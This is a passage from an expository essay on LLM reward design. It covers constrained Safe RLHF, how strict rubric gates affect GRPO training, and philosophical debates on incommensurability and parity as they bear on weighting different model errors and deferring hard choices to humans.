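$R$ is helpfulness, $C$ is cost, and $d$ controls how strict the limit is. The algorithm trains the policy on $R-\lambda C$. It adjusts the weight $\lambda$ until the policy meets the limit, raising it when the average cost is over the limit and lowering it when the average cost is under.

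*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this an expected safety constraint. It lets low-cost answers make up for high-cost ones. With $d=0$, nine answers with a cost of −1 make up for one with a cost of 8. In the example with three answers, say the developer wants the most accuracy possible with a completeness of at least 0.4. If every answer must meet the limit, the policy gives the balanced answer, (0.4, 0.4). If only the average must meet it, the policy does better by giving the first answer 60% of the time and the second 40%, which averages (0.6, 0.4).

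Three rounds of Safe RLHF made Alpaca-7B, an early open model, both more helpful and less harmful in human evaluations. The method takes a lot of compute, and *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that it involves training three models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that it offers no formal guarantee that the trained model meets the limit, and replaces the constraint with one that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, which constrains the whole distribution of harm scores instead of the average. That comes closer to the original aim, because a good average can no longer make up for rare but very harmful answers.

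### How strict gates weaken the learning signal

GRPO learns only from differences within a group of outputs, and a strict gate removes many of those differences. Suppose the policy meets each criterion 80% of the time, independently of the others, and the software samples eight outputs per prompt.

| Criteria that must all hold | Outputs that pass | Groups with both passes and failures |
|---|---|---|
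| 5 | 33% | 96% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% |
| 20 | 1% | 9% |

ProRubric's experiments showed this effect when all the criteria were merged into a single group. Between 63% and 66% of the sampled groups then had identical rewards. Compared with using several groups, appropriateness was about the same, but coverage fell from 35.0 to 33.5.

A gate also changes how much each improvement is rewarded. If criteria are met independently, the gain from improving one is proportional to the probability that all the others in its group are met. Suppose a group has ten equally weighted criteria and the policy meets nine of them 80% of the time each. Raising the chance of meeting the tenth by ten percentage points then adds 1.3 points out of 100 to the group's expected credit, compared with 1 point under a sum. If the policy meets the other nine only 50% of the time each, the same improvement adds 0.02 points.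 A strict group therefore works best for things the policy can nearly do already.

Judge errors also matter more when a group passes only if every criterion in it does. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of criteria at random, a perfect answer passes a strict group of ten only 60% of the time, but under a sum it still averages 95% of the credit. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) also favors sums because independent errors average out over many criteria. Judges also give credit wrongly. In Mahmoud and colleagues' data, 36% of wrongly awarded credits were for criteria that asked for several things when the answer supplied only some of them. Grouping creates more criteria of this kind. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats bundling several requirements without partial credit as a defect in a rubric.

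Sums can also stop providing a training signal when every answer in a group scores the same. Late in one training run described in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight answers received full rubric credit in 41.2% of groups. But early in training, a sum usually distinguishes a poor answer from a slightly better one, when a strict gate gives both zero. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends keeping partial credit for this reason. In the ProRubric study, partial credit within each group barely reduced appropriateness. Yu and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by keeping only prompts on which at least one of eight sampled answers failed an essential criterion, which removed about three quarters of one dataset.

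### The priorities that remain

None of these methods spares the developer from setting priorities. They replace some of the weights with other choices.

| Method | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|
| Gate | Which criteria are essential, and what reward a failed answer gets |
| Conditioned reward | Which quality comes first, and how good it must be |
| Dependency graph | Which criteria depend on which, and how much credit survives a failure |
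| Concave transformation | Where the score is good enough, and how steeply to penalise anything below |
| Constraint | How much harm to allow, on average or in each answer |
| Holistic score | Which judge to use, and what to tell it about importance |

Some of these choices are easier than setting a weight. A physician may not be able to say how many pieces of minor advice are worth as much as advice to call an ambulance, but can say that an answer without that advice has failed.

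A gate stops good scores from making up for an essential error within a single answer, but training averages the reward over many answers, so good scores on some answers can still make up for essential errors in others. Suppose a careful policy passes the gate in 99% of its answers and scores 0.6 on those, while a bolder one passes in 90% and scores 0.8. If failed answers get 0, the average rewards before normalisation are 0.594 and 0.72, so the bolder policy gets the higher average although it makes the essential error ten times as often. The careful policy gets the higher average only if the reward for a failed answer is below −1.4. So the developer still has to decide how bad the error is, compared with everything else that could be good about the answer, when setting that reward.

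## Whether some errors have no common measure

When we judge how bad one error is compared with another, we assume the comparison has an answer, and many philosophers think some comparisons don't. Suppose a clinic's assistant can make two errors. In output A, it tells a caller that a named patient has depression and which drug they take for it. In output B, it falsely tells a patient that their tablets are safe to take with alcohol, which will probably make them ill for a few days. A reviewer who knows all this may be unable to say which output is worse, and may doubt more facts would help.

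### No unit, no ranking or no knowledge

The two errors may lack a common unit. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) calls two things incommensurable when no scale of units measures both. We can often rank such things anyway. No unit measures how much a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each contribute to a person's well-being, but the achievement clearly contributes more. Similarly, leaking a patient's whole medical file is clearly worse than misstating how many tablets come in a packet.

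Two outputs are incomparable if neither is better, they aren't equally good, and no other positive comparison between them holds. Research can't supply a ranking in that case. It can help when a ranking exists but nobody knows it, perhaps because nobody has studied what happens to people whose diagnosis leaks.

The philosopher Joseph Raz treats "incommensurable" and "incomparable" as synonyms, while Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, use "incommensurable" for every case in which the usual rankings seem to fail. They also stress that we always compare things in some respect. If one reviewer is thinking about harm to patients and another about the clinic's legal risk, they are only answering different questions, though they may seem to face a deep problem.

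The lack of a common unit for different errors is less of a problem for a reward than the inability to rank some outputs. Conjoint measurement can supply the unit, but only if the ordering of whole outputs is complete. If two outputs are incomparable, no weighted sum can match the ordering, because a sum always scores one output higher or gives them equal scores.

A forum post, *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, uses the distinction to argue against training separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Refusing to explain how to build a bomb is better for humanity than explaining it, even if helpfulness and harmlessness have no common unit. The post proposes asking people which of two answers benefits humanity more. A commenter objected that developers have no access to such a goal. The post's argument also doesn't rule out separate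 scores, because comparisons of whole answers can supply their weights.

### The small-improvement argument

The main argument that some pairs have none of the usual rankings needs one more output. Let A+ be the same as A, except that the assistant doesn't name the drug. The reviewer then makes three judgements:

1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.

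If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, so A+ would be better than B. The reviewer says it isn't, so A and B are not equally good. Since neither is better, A is not better than B, worse than B, or equally good.

A weighted sum can't reproduce these judgements. If A and B both lose 10 points and naming the drug is worth half a point, A+ loses 9.5 and ranks above B. If A and B have different totals, the sum ranks one above the other, which the reviewer has already rejected.

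The same pattern can apparently arise without ignorance, so the reviewer need not be unsure. *Hard Choices* gives the example of someone who tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds that neither tastes better to them. They add whipped cream to the pie, which definitely improves it, and still find that neither tastes better. Ignorance seems impossible here because they can hardly be wrong about their own taste at that moment.

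The example is less helpful for errors in a model's outputs. No reviewer can say with the same authority how much a leaked diagnosis hurts someone else, and the harm from a false statement about alcohol depends on who reads it. Chang also argues that we can be certain enough for practical purposes that neither option is better, though higher stakes require more certainty. That is plausible, but a developer should still look for missing facts before concluding that a comparison has no answer.

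The judgements also hold only within limits. If the assistant left out the patient's name as well, the breach would be so slight that most reviewers would prefer it to the false statement about alcohol. A reviewer who can't give two errors an exact relative weight can therefore still reject many weights as too high or too low.

### Incomparability, parity or vagueness

Raz described the test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), which Andersson and Herlitz quote. Two valuable options are incommensurable if neither is better than the other and some actual or possible third option is better than one of them but not better than the other. Raz concluded that such options can't be compared, and thought that in some cases refusing to compare is part of valuing something properly. For example, someone who would put a price on time with their spouse has misunderstood the relationship. A clinic might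 say the same about trading its patients' confidentiality for more accurate answers.

If options are incomparable, it is hard to see how anyone could choose between them for a reason. Raz answers that someone who can't compare a pear with a banana may still choose the pear because they want it. *Hard Choices* objects that if the want was relevant from the start, the comparison should already have included it, and using it again counts it twice. If the want wasn't relevant, bringing it in replaces the original choice with a different one.

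Chang also argues that the options in such cases are comparable. A privacy breach slight enough to be clearly less bad than B can be made worse in tiny steps until it becomes A. The slight breach is comparable with B, and Chang thinks that a tiny change in one respect can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so A must be comparable with B too. Critics question the claim about tiny changes, which resembles the reasoning that removing one grain never stops a heap from being a heap.

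Chang herself thinks A and B are on a par, which is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. If one option is better, the difference between the two has a size and a direction. If they are equally good, the difference is zero. If they are on a par, the difference has a size but favours neither. The sorbet and the pie are both delicious in different ways, and the difference in how they taste isn't zero, whereas it would be zero between two identical bowls of sorbet.

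The main objection to parity is that we don't need a new relation if something familiar explains the same cases. John Broome, in a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, thinks the explanation is vagueness. "Worse" has borderline cases, just as "bald" does. We could make it precise in several ways, and each would rank A and B, but some would make A worse and others B, so it would be neither definitely true nor definitely false that A is worse. For a reward, each precise meaning would correspond to a set of weights.

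Broome once based this view on a principle that ruled out any other explanation. On that principle, if X is definitely not better than Y, but it isn't definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. Broome now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers to take holidays in large countries but doesn't otherwise care about their size. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is therefore definitely not a better destination than France, while France might be better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better. But France could be definitely better only if it were definitely large. Rabinowicz, in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, also doubts that vagueness rules out the alternatives. The view doesn't depend on the principle, though, and Elson defends it on other grounds in *Incommensurability as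 Vagueness*.

Chang replies, in another chapter of the same book, that we can settle a vague question by decree. If someone is borderline bald, choosing a precise meaning of "bald" settles whether they are bald. But if the clinic declares that a privacy breach is worse than a false statement, people can still sensibly ask whether it is. A defender of vagueness could say that questions about value are special and always stay open. Chang answers that vagueness then no longer explains why the choice is hard. This seems a good objection to treating hard choices as a problem about words, but it doesn't show that parity is the right alternative.

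### How separate choices can add up to a mistake

Broome's current argument for vagueness concerns a series of choices, and a similar series could easily arise in model development. Suppose a team trains three versions of a policy and measures two kinds of error.

| Version | Privacy breaches per 10,000 answers | False medical statements per 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 10 |
| Q | 6 | 5 |
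| R | 7 | 6 |

The team first compares P with Q, finds neither better, picks P and deletes Q. Later it trains R, finds neither P nor R better, and picks R. Each choice looks acceptable on its own, but the team now has a version that is worse than Q in both respects.

No single exchange rate supports both choices. P has a lower total penalty than Q only if a breach counts as more than 1.25 false statements, and R has a lower total penalty than P only if a breach counts as less than 0.8. On Broome's account, at least one of the choices is therefore wrong under every precise meaning of "better", which explains why the team has made a mistake. If the versions are instead incomparable or on a par, Broome thinks it is much harder to say what the team did wrong.

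Chang accepts that consequence, and thinks hard choices leave people free to change careers or move house even when they lose something by it. This is reasonable for a person's own life, but less convincing for a company whose patients suffer the extra errors. Whichever view of hard choices is right, the team has a practical reason to choose one rate and use it for both comparisons.

### What a combined reward and preference data leave out

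*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang 2025, presented at FAccT 2026) argues that agents built as optimisers can't recognise hard choices. If they maximise a weighted sum, they can't represent two options as neither ranked nor tied.

An agent could instead list the undominated options, which engineers call the Pareto frontier. An option is undominated if no other option matches it on every objective and beats it on at least one. This list doesn't identify hard choices either, because choosing between two options on it can be easy. Wang's extreme example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Each option is better in one respect, so both are on the list. The list also includes options that someone finds exactly equal, such as two mixtures of apples and oranges that they would happily swap.

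Records of what people chose don't show which choices were hard. Suppose someone travels to Lisbon instead of Barcelona. They may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily because they couldn't compare the two, or come to prefer it after long thought. The record is the same in all three cases. Training on human preferences treats each choice as evidence of a preference that may not have existed.

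More votes don't solve this problem. If half of all annotators choose A and half choose B, they may find the outputs equally bad, disagree with each other or be picking at random. Small improvements are hard to interpret too. In the earlier example of fitted weights, removing an irrelevant clause raised the share of people choosing an answer only from 50% to 55%, although the clause had a definite weight. A developer with a few hundred votes could easily miss such a shift and might wrongly conclude that the improvement made no difference.

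Wang considers giving annotators an "incommensurable" button but doubts that they could tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty. A developer could avoid the technical term by showing each reviewer A, B and A+ (a slightly improved A) and asking them to compare every pair. This would reveal when a reviewer doesn't regard A and B as equal, but not whether the reason is ignorance, vagueness or parity.

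Wang's argument applies most directly to systems such as self-driving cars, whose planners score possible routes and take the best one. A language model can write that a choice is hard. Wang points out that its trade-offs are made during training, when developers optimise a combined reward. But a reward that can't represent a hard choice could still train a policy to point one out. A rubric could give credit for explaining both risks and asking a clinician to decide, as long as reviewers can say which prompts call for it. Wang thinks collecting enough reliable labels would be impractical, and that predicting when people hesitate is not the same as weighing the values, but a good prediction may be enough for an assistant that only has to stop and ask.

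Wang also distinguishes hard choices from disagreement between people. The experts on a panel could all be certain that several sets of weights are acceptable and that none is uniquely correct. Collecting more opinions wouldn't narrow the range, because the panel already agrees on it.

### Passing hard choices to people

Chang wants AI systems to recognise hard choices and hand them to people. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview, Chang says current systems don't recognise such choices and force a solution, which may not be the one we would have chosen. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang explains why a random pick wouldn't do. When a machine faces uncertainty, incomparability or vagueness, nothing about the options themselves forbids flipping a coin. When the options are on a par, Chang thinks how they compare never justifies a coin flip, although someone short of time might have another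 reason to use one.

A person can instead commit to an option, which on Chang's view creates a new reason in its favour. If a clinic's staff commit themselves to confidentiality, a breach may then count for more in that clinic, and the weights should change accordingly. This is the most distinctive and most disputable part of the proposal. It is easier to believe that a person can create a reason to stay in a career by committing to it than that a clinic can make a leaked diagnosis worse for the patient by committing to confidentiality.

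*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a project led by Chang to build such systems. A recruitment tool, for example, would rank most candidates itself and flag the hard choices. The hiring committee would then decide which values matter most, and its decision would change how the tool ranks later candidates. The project was planned for one year and used toy models, so it can't show how well the idea would work at the scale of language model training.

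Human review could take a lot of work. GRPO with eight outputs per prompt produces 28 pairs of outputs, so 10,000 prompts produce 280,000 pairs. If 5% of them are hard and a reviewer needs two minutes for each, one pass through the prompts takes about 470 hours. Reviewers have to make new decisions on the next pass because the policy has changed. Asking people about a few typical conflicts or finished versions of the policy takes much less time, but their answers then have to cover many cases they never saw.

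Deferring during use has other drawbacks. Wang notes that a car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be dangerous and would defeat the purpose of automating it. A patient who asks about tablets at night may be unable to wait for a clinician. And the person in the conversation is sometimes the wrong one to ask. The caller in output A, for example, shouldn't decide whether the patient's diagnosis stays private.

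Wang discusses two alternatives to deferring. Picking at random is fast and takes few resources, but it seems wrong for serious choices and may make it harder to hold anyone accountable. Letting the agent revise its own objectives until it has a preference would be more like human deliberation, but would make the agent harder to predict and control. For the clinic, a rule that staff have approved in advance seems better than either.

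### What an unavoidable rate proves

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that keeping a list of undominated policies only postpones the problem. When the system has to act, someone must select one policy. They can use unstated weights, pick arbitrarily, or ask people about each decision, which takes too much labour at scale. Spizzirri's example is a content moderation system that has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. Keeping the four scores separate doesn't avoid the conflict, because the system must still either remove a post or keep it.

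Whether or not some errors have no common measure, training produces one policy, which will make some errors more often than others. If the developer refuses to state an exchange rate between errors, the scales of the scores and the defaults of the software will set one anyway. A stated rate is better because other people can check it, object to it and apply it consistently.

The reply is right about what training requires, with one qualification. A reward with fixed weights sets exact exchange rates between errors, but choosing between finished policies usually implies only a range of rates. A team that picks P over Q acts as if a breach counts as more than 1.25 false statements. The team may have had a rate of 2 in mind, or 20, or no rate.

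A developer has to use some rate, but that doesn't show the rate is correct. A speed limit also has to be some number, yet few people think that 50 is exactly right and 49 is a mistake. Similarly, a reward that penalizes one breach as much as three false statements doesn't show that the two are equally bad. If reviewers would also have accepted two or four false statements, the developer should say so. Otherwise, readers may mistake a practical decision for a finding about how bad the errors are.

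Spizzirri overstates the opposite conclusion. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri argues that basic values have no common measure, so outcomes have no complete ordering and there are no correct weights to find. But the lack of a common measure doesn't rule out a complete ordering, because things without one can still be ranked, like the pie and the lifetime's achievement. And even if no weights are uniquely correct, many are plainly wrong. A reward that penalises a spelling mistake more than a leaked medical file is wrong whether hard choices come from incomparability, parity or vagueness.

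Spizzirri doesn't object to specifying values, but thinks it becomes dangerous when the specification stops changing in response to what the system does. This is a good reason to review a stated rate when new kinds of error appear. The team should then recheck its earlier choices at the new rate, so that it doesn't repeat the mistake with versions P, Q and R.

### Several sets of weights or several models

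Wang suggests recognising hard choices by using several reward models with slightly different weights, each representing one acceptable view. The agent prefers one output to another only if every model ranks it higher. For example, the agent might compare an output containing one privacy breach with outputs containing only false statements, where the acceptable rates range from 1.5 to 5 false statements per breach.

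| Other output | Better at a rate of 1.5 | Better at a rate of 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 false statements | The breach | The false statements | Hard choice |
| 2 false statements | The breach | The false statements | Hard choice |
| 1 false statement | The false statement | The false statement | Clear preference |

Removing one of the three false statements improves the second output but doesn't settle the choice between the two outputs, as in the small-improvement argument, until another is removed as well. This is an advantage over a single sum, and a developer could use it to decide which outputs need human review.

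However, Wang expects this method to be slower and more expensive than a single reward, and hasn't tested it. Someone must also decide which rates are acceptable, and the ends of the range are as exact as a single rate would be, so a developer who accepts 1.5 but not 1.4 should be able to say why. Using a range also doesn't distinguish a hard choice from ignorance, because a developer who thinks there is one correct rate but doesn't know it could use the same range.

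If training needs one number, combining the reward models' scores also removes the disagreement between them. Averaging several weighted sums gives another weighted sum with averaged weights. Taking the lowest total gives a more cautious reward, but it still ranks or ties every pair. The developer could instead drop the pairs on which the models disagree. Training would then give no direct guidance on hard choices, and the policy's behaviour there would depend on its starting point and on side effects of the rest of the training.

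Training several policies at different rates lets a clinic choose the balance it prefers. Each policy still has its own rate, so this passes the choice to the clinic without removing it. The earlier objection to separate models also applies, because the patient whose diagnosis leaks may have had no say in which model the clinic uses. The developer also has to test every model for rare, serious errors, and finding a breach that occurs twice in 10,000 answers takes a large sample of each model's answers.
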